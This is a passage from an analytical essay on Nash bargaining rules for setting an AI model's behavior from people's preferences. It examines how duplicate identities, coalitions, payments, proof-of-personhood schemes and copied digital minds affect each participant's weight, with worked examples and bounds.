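The exponents add up to w however the participant divides it. In the medication example, if the tenth person splits a weight of 1 over three accounts as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the referral to a pharmacist (B) still has a probability of 1/10.

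This is consistent with the proof that no rule can be both proportional and false-name-proof, because that proof covers only rules that receive just a list of entries. Here the rule also receives the weights, so it can distinguish nine people with a weight of 1 each from one person using nine names with a total weight of 1. Groups keep a proportional guarantee, measured by their share of the total weight.

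If the fallback is a random draw, the developer also has to make each name's chance of being drawn proportional to its weight, because otherwise extra names would still improve their owner's fallback.

Fixed weights don't stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Brandl and colleagues point out that people can gain by pretending to like a popular project less than they do. In their two-person example from earlier, the person who values A at 1 and B at 3 gets a utility of 1.5 by reporting honestly. If they claim that A is worth nothing to them, B's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and their true utility rises to 2, even though their weight stays the same.

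### Weights from degrees of belief

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a person's degrees of belief in moral theories as the weights. They note that the weighted product satisfies clone independence, meaning that it makes no difference whether a theory appears once with its full degree of belief or as two identical theories that split that degree of belief between them.

They compare this with the "my favorite theory" approach, which follows whichever theory the person believes most. If someone gives 40% to one theory and 60% to another, this approach follows the second. But if a philosopher redescribes the second theory as two variants with 30% each, which agree about every available option, the approach switches to the first. Under the weighted product, each variant has an exponent of 0.3, and these add up to the original 0.6, so the result stays the same.

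Degrees of belief work well as bargaining weights because they add up to 1, and listing a theory twice doesn't make anyone believe it more. With moral theories, nobody is creating duplicates to exploit the rule, so clone independence only has to protect against arbitrary differences in how the theories are described.

People have no comparable quantity to use as a weight. A developer could weight participants by how likely each is to be right, but most disagreements about an assistant's behavior come from people wanting different things. Even where expertise matters, as it does for medication doses, weighting people this way would let the developer decide whose opinion counts.

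Even when the weights are agreed, a person's influence also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose all ten people have a weight of 1 and the developer will withdraw the assistant if they don't agree. The nine people who want a direct answer value withdrawal at −4, and the tenth person values it at 0. If p is the probability of the referral, the product is (5 − p)⁹ × p, which is largest at p = 0.5. If the nine instead value withdrawal at −9, the tenth person gets the referral with certainty.

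Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for two theories and two options, to find out when a theory with very little support could dictate a decision. Suppose a theory has 1% of the belief and regards disagreement as no worse than its rival's favorite option. It gets its own way completely if, for the rival, the loss in going from giving in to disagreement is more than 99 times the loss in going from the rival's favorite option to giving in.

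The outcome also depends on whether the parties bargain over several choices separately or together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a person divides her belief equally between two theories and faces two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. The donation matters more under the first theory, and the killing matters more under the second. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, maximizing the Nash product means tossing a coin both times, which gives each theory an expected score of 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If they bargain over both choices together, each theory gets its preferred option on the choice that matters more to it, and both score 9.

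They regard this dependence as a serious defect, since any division into separate decisions is arbitrary and bargaining over everything at once is impractical. This is partly why they tentatively prefer to maximize expected moral value, the counterpart of the sum rule. A developer faces the same problem, because giving everyone equal weight on each kind of prompt can lead to a policy that everyone likes less than the one that equal weight over the whole policy would produce.

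### Weights from money

Brandl and colleagues set each donor's exponent in the Nash product to the amount the donor paid into the pool, so a donor gains nothing by splitting a payment between two names.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a donor benefits from contributing more. If donors simply approve or disapprove of each project, contributing an extra ε dollars raises the total spent on projects the donor approves of by at least ε dollars. If donors like some acceptable projects more than others, the extra contribution raises the donor's utility by at least ε, on a scale where a dollar spent on their least-liked acceptable project counts as 1.

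The proof relies on the outcome staying the same when a contribution is split among donors with identical preferences. Raising a contribution from $7 to $10 therefore has the same effect as adding a $3 donor with the same preferences, so the proof only needs to compare contributing with not contributing. Let U be the fraction of the pool that goes to projects the donor approves of. Brandl and colleagues show that as the donor gives more, U rises at a rate of at least (1 − U) divided by the size of the pool. Approved projects receive U times the pool. An extra dollar adds U dollars to this amount because the pool is larger, and at least 1 − U dollars because U is larger, for a total of at least one dollar.

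The increase can be larger if other donors are flexible. Suppose one donor gives $1 and approves of projects X and Y, while another gives $1 and approves only of Y. Maximizing the Nash product puts all $2 into Y, which satisfies both. If a third donor adds $1 and approves only of X, the $3 is divided equally between the projects. The third donor's $1 has moved $1.50 to X, and the extra $0.50 comes from the flexible donor.

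In this example, the rule can also determine where each donor's money goes. The donors who approve of only one project give their dollar to it, and the flexible donor gives 50 cents to each. Brandl and colleagues prove that such a division always exists, so no donor has to pay for a project they consider worthless. The division splits each donor's contribution in proportion to the utility they get from each project.

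They also prove that no efficient rule can guarantee the stronger result that a donor's extra dollar does as much good, by the donor's own values, as it would if the donor spent it on their favorite project. Suppose three people have $1 each. Each has a pet project worth 1.6 per dollar to them and nothing to the others, and all three value a compromise project at 1 per dollar. Maximizing the Nash product puts all $3 into the compromise, which gives everyone 3. But if the third person stays out, the other two still put $2 into the compromise, so the third gets 2 from that and 1.6 from spending $1 on their pet project, for a total of 3.6. This temptation to stay out matters for charities, but it matters less for an assistant with a single policy, because nobody can withdraw their share of influence and use it to control part of that policy alone.

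Money weights favor the rich. If nine people pay $1 each, a tenth person can get half of the total weight for $9 and nine tenths for $81. These sums might be a sacrifice for one person and trivial for another, so the weights reflect wealth as well as strength of preference. Donors can reply that the money is theirs and pays for the projects. This reply is weaker for a vote on an assistant's behavior, because someone who pays for an exponent doesn't fund the behavior in the same way.

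A developer might try to limit the influence of wealth by making weight rise more slowly than payment, or by capping it. This brings back the reward for splitting. Suppose again that nine people pay $1 each and the tenth person has $9 to spend:

| Weight for a payment of r dollars | Probability of B if the tenth person uses one name | Probability of B if the tenth person uses nine names |
|---|---|---|
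| r | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √r | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| r, but at most 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| r² | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Suppose each name's weight is a function f of its payment. Splitting a payment between two names never adds weight exactly when f(a) + f(b) is at most f(a + b) for all payments a and b. Pooling payments under one name never adds weight exactly when the sum is at least f(a + b). Both conditions hold only if weight is proportional to payment. A system that doesn't know who is behind each name can therefore protect itself from both splitting and pooling only by giving someone who pays a hundred times as much a hundred times the weight.

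### One weight per person

Most people who object to copies want each person to have a weight of 1. The developer then needs a register of everyone whose preferences are supposed to count, because anyone left out has a weight of zero. The developer must also recognize a person who tries to enroll again, even months later and under a different name, and replace lost credentials without leaving the old ones active.

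Even a perfect register can fail if people can transfer their credentials. If the tenth person pays one of the nine for the use of their account, the register still contains ten real people with one account each. But the list now has eight entries for A and two for B, so the probability of B rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Creating an extra account would have raised it only to 0.18, because that adds an entry for B without removing one for A.

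John Douceur explained in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why an open network cannot build such a register by itself. A computer's only information about others on the network is the messages they send, and one machine can send messages under many names. Without an authority that vouches for identities, the computer can only test the others directly or accept names that others vouch for.

In a direct test, participants must use up a scarce resource, such as computing power, storage or bandwidth, for each name they claim. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so someone with ten times that participant's resources can pass it under ten names. The tests must also take place at the same time, since otherwise an attacker can reuse the same resources for each new name and create as many names as they like. Vouching doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with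 enough accepted names can use them to vouch for new ones. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

A resource test therefore weights people by their computing power or spare time, much as contributions weight them by money in Brandl and colleagues' work. To get one weight per person, the developer needs an authority or a resource of which everyone has exactly one.

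Proof-of-personhood schemes are attempts to find such a resource. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people gather in different places at the same hour and each person receives one token. Holding the gatherings at the same hour meets Douceur's requirement that the tests be simultaneous, and nobody can collect two tokens because nobody can be in two places at once. World, formerly called Worldcoin, opened to the public in 2023. It photographs people's irises, turns each image into a code and compares it with the codes of people already enrolled. Other schemes rely on government documents or on existing members vouching for new ones.

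Each scheme leaves some people out or requires trust in somebody. Gatherings exclude people who can't travel at the appointed time, documents exclude people who have none, and iris scans require trust in the device and its operator. No scheme covers everyone, so a developer who used one today would give its members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.

The privacy objections are strongest for biometrics, because a person whose iris code leaks cannot get new irises. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin to stop collecting biometric data, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Any register, biometric or not, that can recognize a person who returns under another name might also let its operator track that person across services or connect them to opinions they gave in confidence.

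*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes a way to reduce this risk. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website sees the same pseudonym whenever that person returns, but can't match it to the one they use elsewhere. This is enough for bargaining, because the developer only needs to know whether two entries come from the same person. But if several issuers operate independently, someone could get a credential from each, and their weight could be as high as the number of issuers.

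### When several people bargain as one

A register of individuals identifies the person behind each name, but it doesn't settle whether the individual is the right unit. Unions, political parties and countries often bargain through one representative, and a developer might prefer to consult ten organizations instead of ten million people.

Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that people can do worse by bargaining as a single party than they would separately, a result known as the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three people divide a dollar and get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them join and bargain as a single party, the solution gives each party half, so each of the two gets a quarter.

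*Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001) extends the Nash solution to groups. It shows that when nobody can achieve anything unless everyone agrees, which is called pure bargaining, forming a group never benefits its members. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives the formula, in which each member of a group of c people gets an exponent of 1/c, so every group has a total weight of 1. It also shows that five existing solutions, all more general, reduce to this formula in bargaining problems.

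Suppose n people divide a dollar. If k of them merge, n − k + 1 parties remain, and each member of the merged group gets 1/(k(n − k + 1)) instead of 1/n. Since k(n − k + 1) exceeds n by (k − 1)(n − k), the members lose unless the group has only one member or includes everyone. If nine people out of ten merge, each gets an eighteenth of the dollar instead of a tenth. If the nine people in the medication example merge, the probability of B rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

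Chae and Heidhues's explanation, which Vidal Puga discusses, is that the members of a group exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which benefits the outsiders.

The formula with exponents of 1/c is also what the developer wants for duplicate accounts. If one person controls c accounts, treating those accounts as a group gives each an exponent of 1/c and the person a total of 1. Under one of the axioms that Chae and Heidhues use, a group of identical members can send a single delegate without changing what a member gets. This requirement is sensible for one person's accounts, but it gives a group of nine people the same total weight as one person.

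Vidal Puga's fix lets people keep their right to propose when they join a group, which weights each group by its size. Each group agrees on a proposal, and then a random draw decides which group's proposal goes to the others. If two of three people dividing a dollar form a group, the group has two thirds of the weight, and each member still gets a third of the dollar.

He tests the repair on an example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which each person can also achieve something alone or with one partner, so that forming a group can pay. Players 1 and 2 join forces against player 3. How each of them fares depends on how much the two can achieve by themselves:

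| What players 1 and 2 can achieve together | Each one's payoff if separate | As a group with one right to propose | As a group that keeps both rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

With the repair, players gain by joining forces in both cases. In the published version of the paper, Vidal Puga shows that the paradox disappears for all convex games, in which a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

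The repair has a drawback that Vidal Puga acknowledges and partly defends. Suppose two people divide a dollar equally, and then a third person who contributes nothing joins the second. Their group now has two of the three people, so it gets two thirds of the dollar. The second person keeps 7/12 of the dollar and the newcomer gets 1/12. Vidal Puga argues that the newcomer may really strengthen the group's position, as when a negotiator has to check with a spouse before agreeing. But the second person has still raised their share from 1/2 to 7/12 by adding a name to their side, as a copier does.

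In Chae and Moulin's family of solutions, merging leaves people's combined power unchanged only at α = 1, where a group's power is proportional to its size. A developer who chooses that value has to know how many members each group really has.

The paradox matters less where membership is fixed. An earlier version of the 2007 paper, *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, gives the example of countries negotiating over greenhouse gas emissions, where each country is a coalition of local governments that cannot leave. People in large countries still have less weight each than people in small ones, but they can't respond by splitting up. Online communities and interest groups can, so they are likely to divide if a developer gives each organization a weight of 1.

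### Copied digital minds

So far, an extra name has never meant an extra holder of interests. That could change if some computer programs have experiences and preferences that matter morally. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this possibility in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) and point out that software is easy to copy exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow much faster than a human one.

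Suppose the tenth participant in the medication example is a digital mind that makes eight copies of itself, and all nine want B. Nobody has submitted a false name, and a perfect register would list nine separate minds. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give them.

The case for full weight is that each copy has its own life. If one of them suffers, the others don't feel it. Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences. Copies also diverge once they begin to have different experiences. It would be unfair to make identical twins share one vote, and on this view it would be equally unfair to make two digital minds share one because of how they came into existence. With a weight of 1 each, the nine minds raise the probability of B to 9/18, or 0.5.

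The objection is that this makes it possible to manufacture political power. Human parents also add voters, but it takes many years, and they can't be sure how their children will vote. A digital mind that could copy itself once a day, with every copy doing the same, would have more than eight billion copies after 33 days. If each had a weight of 1, whoever controlled the most hardware would eventually control the outcome.

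Dividing the original's weight among the copies removes this incentive. Each of the nine minds has an exponent of 1/9, so the exponents add up to 1 and the probability of B stays at 0.1. But the copies did not choose to be created. After ten rounds of doubling, each of the 1,024 minds has less than a thousandth of the weight of a mind that was never copied, even if by then the 1,024 have different lives and disagree with each other. An operator could also reduce a mind's influence by copying it against its will.

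A compromise would let copies start with shared weight and gain more as they diverge. This delays the reward for copying, but an operator willing to wait still gets it. Uncertainty about whether copies count separately doesn't remove the reward either. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that they do and uses the expected weight, nine copies have a weight of 5 and the probability of B is 5/14, or about 0.36. Each further copy adds 0.5 to the weight.

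The remaining option is to give every mind full weight and limit copying. A mind might need a permit to copy itself, or be allowed to do so only after another mind has ceased to exist. This treats all existing minds equally and limits the total weight. But it restricts a freedom that humans have, and it requires an authority that can monitor the hardware on which minds run, which is harder than keeping a register of people.

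Limits on copying would not settle how much weight to give a copy made illegally. An illegal copy would have the same interests as a legal one, and denying it any weight would punish it for something its creator did. Giving it full weight would reward the creator if the two still agree. The developer could take the copy's weight from the creator, so that the total stays the same, but this works only if the creator is a participant with weight to lose, and a company that copies minds to influence the outcome may not be one.

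## The view that the gain need only be bounded

A developer could also keep the Nash product and the open list and accept that some people will add copies of themselves. On this view, copying is tolerable if the copier gains little, pays for it, or does little harm to everyone else. The impossibility results support this view, because a rule that makes copies worthless cannot provide proportional guarantees, and a register of people is expensive and incomplete.

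Designers of other systems have settled for limiting the gain. *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets* (2024) describes a scheme that rewards people for passing information through a network. In one version, anyone who creates fake accounts earns less than twice what they would have earned honestly, provided that no participant has too much of the network's capacity. The Nash product similarly limits the gain from a single copy, but the limit rises with the number of copies.

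### A ceiling on the copier's gain

Thomson and Lensberg wrote a book on bargaining in which the number of parties can vary, but the following ceiling for the Nash product seems to have no published proof. The ceiling follows from the first-order condition if the developer can mix behaviors freely, copies do not move the disagreement point, and some outcome gives everyone a positive gain.

Let zᵢ be participant i's gain at the Nash solution with weights wᵢ, and let vᵢ be their gain at any other feasible outcome. As in the earlier proof that a weight guarantees a minimum gain, a small step toward the other outcome changes participant i's gain by a fraction proportional to vᵢ/zᵢ − 1, and the weighted total of these changes cannot be positive. Therefore

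w₁v₁/z₁ + … + wₙvₙ/zₙ ≤ w₁ + … + wₙ

The division of donors' money that Brandl and colleagues proved possible follows from a version of this condition.

Now let xᵢ be participant i's gain when all n people enter once, and yᵢ their gain when participant 1 has k identities. Both outcomes are feasible, so we can use the condition twice. Starting from the honest solution, it gives

y₁/x₁ + y₂/x₂ + … + yₙ/xₙ ≤ n

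and starting from the solution with copies, it gives

k(x₁/y₁) + x₂/y₂ + … + xₙ/yₙ ≤ n + k − 1

Write a for the copier's gain factor, y₁/x₁. By the first inequality, the other n − 1 ratios yᵢ/xᵢ add up to at most n − a. The arithmetic–harmonic mean inequality implies that if n − 1 positive numbers add up to S, their reciprocals add up to at least (n − 1)²/S. The reciprocals here are the ratios xᵢ/yᵢ in the second inequality, so

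k/a + (n − 1)²/(n − a) ≤ n + k − 1

Multiplying by a(n − a), which is positive, and collecting terms gives

(a − 1) × ((n + k − 1)a − nk) ≤ 0

The left side is zero or negative only when a lies between the two values that make a factor zero:

1 ≤ a ≤ nk/(n + k − 1)

A participant's gain cannot grow by a larger factor than their fraction of the list, which copying raises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). In the medication example, the tenth person's utility equals their fraction of the list, so they reach this limit at every k. For two people on the quarter circle, one copy gives a gain factor of 1.15, below the limit of 1.33.

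The limit is always below both k and n when each is at least 2. A person who adds one copy therefore cannot double their gain, and a person on an honest list of ten people cannot multiply theirs by ten, however many copies they add. If c people each enter k times, their average gain factor is at most nk/(n + c(k − 1)) by the same argument, and this limit is 1 when everyone does it.

The limit depends on its assumptions. For two people and one copy, it would be a factor of 1.33. But in the example from Qin and colleagues in which two people could not mix the extreme outcomes directly, one copy raised the first person's gain from 0.19 to 0.67, a factor of about 3.6. A moving fallback also breaks the limit. On the quarter circle with a random draw as the fallback, one copy multiplies the copier's gain by 1.76 if we measure both gains from the honest fallback of 1/2.

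The same ceiling, with k = 2, appears in research on voting power. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) study votes in which a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. They measure power with the Shapley–Shubik index, the chance that a player's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one when players arrive in random order. They prove that a player who splits their weight between two names can multiply this index by at most 2n/(n + 1).

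For example, three players with a weight of 2 each and a quota of 6 all have an index of 1/3. If one of them splits into two players with a weight of 1 each, all four players must agree, so each has an index of 1/4 and the splitter's total rises to 1/2. With a quota of 5, however, the same split cuts the total from 1/3 to 1/6. Splitting can therefore hurt a player, and Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues show that even deciding whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard. Under the Nash product, the lower limit of 1 means that copies never hurt the copier, so a player doesn't need to calculate whether copying is safe before trying it.

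*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that when several large players split into as many names as they like, their combined Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their proportional weight. Copies in the Nash product add weight instead of dividing what a player already has, so the ceiling there keeps rising toward n as the copier adds names.

### Small ratios and large changes in behavior

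A limit on the gain factor is not a limit on how much the assistant's behavior changes. Suppose the nine people in the medication example value a direct answer at 1 and a referral at 9/11, or about 0.82. The tenth person still values only the referral. If p is the probability of the referral, the honest product is

(1 − 2p/11)⁹ × p

which peaks at p = 0.55. One copy makes the last factor p², and the product then peaks at p = 1. The assistant goes from referring users about half the time to always referring them. The tenth person's gain factor is 1/0.55, or 1.82, exactly the limit for one copy among ten people.

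The same thing can happen on a much longer list. If 999 people value the referral at 0.998 and the direct answer at 1, the remaining person can raise the probability of the referral from 0.50 to 1 by adding one copy of themselves.

More generally, suppose a person's honest gain is a fraction s of the most they could have. Adding one copy can raise this fraction to at most s × 2n/(n + 1), and never above 1. The possible increase is largest when these two limits are equal, at s = (n + 1)/(2n), where it is (n − 1)/(2n). That is 0.45 for ten people and almost 0.5 for a thousand.

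A defender of the bounded-gain view can reply that the copier succeeds here only because each of the other 999 people loses so little, about 0.001. But if we can compare utilities between people, those losses add up to about 1, while the copier gains 0.5. A developer who cares about what the assistant does, for instance because people outside the list also use it, may also object to one duplicate entry determining what it does in half of the cases.

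### What honest participants lose

The inequalities also limit the harm to everyone else. In the condition for the solution with copies, the copier's term is k/a. Since a is at most nk/(n + k − 1), this term is at least (n + k − 1)/n. Subtracting it from the total of n + k − 1 and dividing by the number of honest people gives

average of x₂/y₂, …, xₙ/yₙ ≤ (n + k − 1)/n

Each ratio is an honest participant's old gain divided by their new one, so a ratio of 2 means they lost half their gain. In the medication example, each of the nine people has a ratio equal to the maximum average, which is 1.1 when the tenth person has one copy and 1.8 when the tenth person has eight.

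An average can hide a large loss for one person. Suppose one of the nine honest people wants a direct answer and the other eight are equally happy with either behavior. If everyone is honest, each behavior has a probability of 0.5. If the tenth person uses nine identities, the probability of a referral rises to 0.9 and the probability of a direct answer falls to 0.1. The ratio for the person who wants a direct answer is 5, but the average over all nine honest people is 1.44. An attacker can therefore do serious damage to a small minority while most people notice nothing.

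Groups have better protection than individuals. Suppose m honest people are on a list of N entries, and consider any outcome v that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The first-order condition implies that the ratios vᵢ/zᵢ for these m people add up to at most N, because the other entries' ratios cannot be negative. At least one of the m people therefore has a ratio of N/m or less, so that person already gets at least m/N of the gain they would get from v. No group can therefore find an outcome that all its members would prefer even after their gains from it are multiplied by m/N.

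Economists call this property the core. Brandl and colleagues credit Fain and co-authors with proving that the Nash product has it when people's utilities are linear. If m of the N people have the same preferences, each of them gets at least m/N of their best possible gain.

People who agree on less still get some protection. Suppose everyone either likes or dislikes each behavior, and the m honest people have only one liked behavior in common. If v is that behavior, vᵢ is 1 for each of them, so their values of 1/zᵢ add up to at most N. The average of their zᵢ is then at least m/N. Brandl and colleagues attribute this guarantee, called average fair share, to *Fair mixing*. It applies to the group's average, so an individual member may get less.

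These guarantees depend on the total number of extra names, regardless of how many people enter them. If 10 people out of 1,000 enter 20 times each, the list has 1,190 entries. The other 990 people, if they agree, are guaranteed at least 83% of their best possible gain, down from 99% without duplicates. If the same 10 people enter 1,000 times each, the guarantee falls to 9%, so the bounds are reassuring only if something limits the number of names.

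### Charging for extra names

A cost for each name gives copiers a reason to stop. In the medication example with n people instead of ten, someone who has k identities would raise their probability of a referral by

(k + 1)/(n + k) − k/(n + k − 1) = (n − 1)/((n + k − 1)(n + k))

by adding one more. This increase shrinks roughly with the square of the length of the list, so any positive cost eventually exceeds it.

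Suppose there are ten people and each extra name costs the tenth person 0.01, on a scale where their favorite behavior is worth 1. The 21st identity adds 9/(29 × 30), or 0.0103, so it is worth buying, but the 22nd would add only 0.0097. The tenth person therefore stops at 21 identities, which give the referral a probability of 0.7. Subtracting 0.2 for the 20 extra names leaves 0.5, which is 0.4 more than the 0.1 they would have received from an honest entry.

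| Cost per extra name | Identities the copier chooses | Probability of referral | Copier's utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 86 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Any cost above 0.082, the value of the first copy, removes the incentive altogether. With n people, the first copy is worth (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)), slightly less than 1/n, so a cost of 0.01 is enough once the list has 98 people.

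This reasoning doesn't hold for every set of preferences. In the example with people who hardly mind a referral, the first copy is worth 0.45 on a list of ten and almost 0.5 on a list of a thousand. To make copying unprofitable whatever people's preferences are, each extra name would have to reduce the copier's payoff by (n − 1)/(2n) of their best possible gain. That reduction also deters larger attacks, because the ceiling limits the increase to (n − 1)(k − 1)/(nk) when the copier uses k identities, which is no more than the total reduction for the k − 1 extra names.

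Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, let the cost of a name vary between zero, as in the false-name theorems, and infinity, which ordinary mechanism design in effect assumes. Their opening example has the same form as the medication example: a player with x identities competes against y others for a reward R and gets

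Rx/(x + y) − cx

The first identity also carries a cost. With a reward of 10, a cost of 0.1 per identity and three competing identities, entering twice instead of once raises the player's payoff from 2.4 to 3.8. If identities are free, a player always gains by adding another, and a game in which everyone behaves strategically has no equilibrium.

The same formula applies if both sides in the medication example buy names at 0.01 each. Let k be the number of entries for a referral and m the number for a direct answer. Another entry for the referral is worth m/((k + m)(k + m + 1)) to the tenth person, and another entry for the direct answer is worth k/((k + m)(k + m + 1)) to each of the nine. Neither side wants to add or remove entries when k and m are both 25, because the next entry would add 0.0098 and the last one added 0.0102.

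The probability of a referral is then 0.5, as it would be under maximin. Whoever buys an extra name pays its whole cost while all nine people benefit, so the nine stop buying when one person alone would, and they lose the advantage of being more numerous. Together the two sides have spent 0.4 on 40 extra names.

The nine people's copies also lead the tenth person to buy more, since the best number of identities rises from 21 when the other side has nine entries to 25 when it has 25. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009) describes a similar effect among users who pay each other in an artificial currency. As more of them create extra identities, those who don't are worse off and have a stronger reason to start. In the medication example, the effect reverses once the other side has more than 25 entries, and someone facing a hundred honest opponents would buy no copies.

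The cost also matters less to people with more at stake. If a name costs $10, that is 0.01 on this scale for someone who would pay $1,000 for a referral policy, and 0.00001 for a company that would pay $1 million. Against nine honest people, the company would buy 939 extra names for $9,390 and raise the probability of a referral to 0.99.

A developer who can't tell which names are extra has to charge for all of them, including those of honest people. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* mentions one way to do this, which is to require a computer to solve a cryptographic puzzle before each registration. Someone who joins eight others in favor of a direct answer raises its probability only from 8/9 to 9/10, or by 0.011. A fee of 0.082, just enough to deter the tenth person's first copy, would keep this ninth supporter away if influence were their only reason to take part. The fee that protects the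 majority from copies could therefore also stop most of the majority from entering.

### Costs in large markets

Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, derives a cost condition for a different mechanism, which uses prices and slightly relaxed budgets to allocate bundles of indivisible goods. If someone controls k of the n identities in the market, the condition requires their total cost to be at least

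k × K × n^(−1/2 + ε) + C × k/n

where K and C are constants and ε is a small positive number. The first term covers what each identity might gain by misreporting its preferences. The second covers the effect of the false identities on prices, which is proportional to their fraction of the market. If costs meet this condition, nobody can make a lasting profit from false identities as the market grows.

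Dividing by k gives a cost per identity that falls roughly as 1/√n, while the cost that deters a first copy in the medication example falls roughly as 1/n. If the number of entries grows a hundredfold, Nag's cost falls to about a tenth and the medication example's to about a hundredth. Part of the difference is that Nag's cost also has to deter identities that lie, whereas the medication example involves only exact copies.

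Nag also finds that the most anyone can gain from coordinated lies shrinks toward zero if every person's fraction of the identities does. But if an attacker can keep a fixed fraction by adding names as fast as honest people join, and can gain at all from changing the mix of reported preferences, some of that gain remains however large the market becomes.

The results assume that demand responds smoothly to changes in the mix of participants and that each mix leads to a single set of prices. Nag acknowledges that the mechanism guarantees neither. Under the Nash product, in the example with 999 nearly indifferent people, one copy makes up only a thousandth of the list but changes half of the decisions. For one copy to have such a large effect on a longer list, people must be even closer to indifference. If the list grows while the mix of preferences stays the same, a single copy's effect on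 people's gains fades.

### Grouping suspected duplicates

A developer can also reduce the gain by counting together entries that seem to come from the same person. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested this approach on payments for training data. A common proposal is to pay providers according to the Shapley value, which measures how much each provider's data adds to a model's performance, averaged over the orders in which the providers could join. A provider may then earn more by spreading the same data over several accounts.

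The Nash ceiling formula reappears when a model has value only if all the data is present. With n providers, each gets 1/n of the value. If one provider splits into k accounts and all of them are necessary, there are n + k − 1 equal accounts, and that provider's total grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). Burnat and Davidson also obtain the same expression for the value of the next account, and conclude that with any fixed cost per account, the provider eventually stops adding accounts. This result is about dividing money, so it doesn't prove the ceiling for bargaining, where people share an outcome.

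Their defense changes what the Shapley value counts:

1. Software compares the submitted items and links any two that appear to be related, for example because they are nearly identical or have the same recorded source.
2. Items connected by a chain of links form a group, and a standard representation of the group replaces the separate copies.
3. The system calculates the Shapley value of each group instead of each account.
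4. A separate rule divides the group's payment among the accounts that submitted its items.

Burnat and Davidson tried this on an artificial classification task with eight providers, who had 60 examples each. They report the attacker's payment divided by what an honest provider would have received, averaged over 50 runs:

| Attack | Shapley value of accounts | Shapley value of groups based on similarity |
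|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Near-duplicates under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Different items divided among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 |

Grouping removed the profit from duplicates, but it had no effect when the attacker divided different items among accounts. The items were too different to reveal the connection between the accounts, just as no two entries match when identities claim to want different kinds of referral. In that case, only information about who owned the accounts brought the figure back to 1.

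The similarity threshold at which the software links two items also matters. With a loose threshold, the gain from dividing different items rose to 1.84, higher than with no grouping. The best threshold depended on the data. Strict thresholds worked in tests with photographs, but in tests with news articles the strictest ones missed the near-duplicates and left the gain at 1.78. Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a safe range from the data before using the method. On images they had set aside for testing, the attack stopped producing a gain at thresholds of 0.80 and above, close to their predicted lower limit of 0.78.

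Wrongly merging honest providers did more damage than missing a link. In a test with deliberate errors, Burnat and Davidson gave each pair of unrelated items a 40% chance of being linked and divided each group's payment equally among its accounts. The attacker's figure rose to 2.46, compared with 1.13 when the only errors were missed links. An attacker who shares a group with g honest accounts gets 1/(g + 1) of the group's payment with one account but h/(g + h) with h accounts, so after a wrong merge the attacker can take money from honest providers by adding accounts. Dividing the payment in proportion to the number of distinct items from each account reduced the effect of wrong merges by more than half, but this requires a reliable way to decide who owns an item that several accounts submitted.

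Burnat and Davidson's guarantees concern payments. If a developer groups the items to calculate payments but trains the model on everything people submitted, the duplicates can still influence the model. A developer who uses grouping in Nash bargaining must apply it to the weights in the Nash product, because reducing the fee paid to suspected copiers would not change their influence.

Wrong merges hurt honest people in bargaining too. Suppose the tenth person in the medication example has three identities, which gives the referral a probability of 0.25. If the developer merges those three entries into one group with a weight of 1 and leaves the other nine alone, the probability returns to 0.1. But the nine honest entries are also identical. If the developer mistakenly merges them into three groups as well, the probability is 0.25, the same as if nobody had looked for duplicates. If the developer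 merges all nine into one group, it is 0.5.

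## Whether the attack is practical in AI preference data

The choice between these four views depends partly on how easily one person can enter many times and whether the extra entries affect the trained model. Much of the second question can be answered with algebra. The evidence on the first comes mostly from public leaderboards, which don't use the Nash product.

### How copies act during training

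A developer trains a model in small steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the training objective fastest. This direction is the gradient. If the objective is the logarithm of the Nash product, the gradient is

∇u₁/(u₁ − d₁) + ∇u₂/(u₂ − d₂) + … + ∇uₙ/(uₙ − dₙ)

where ∇uᵢ is the gradient of person i's utility. Each identity contributes its own gradient divided by its current gain, so k copies (counting the original) contribute k∇u₁/(u₁ − d₁). Nothing in this calculation removes the factor of k.

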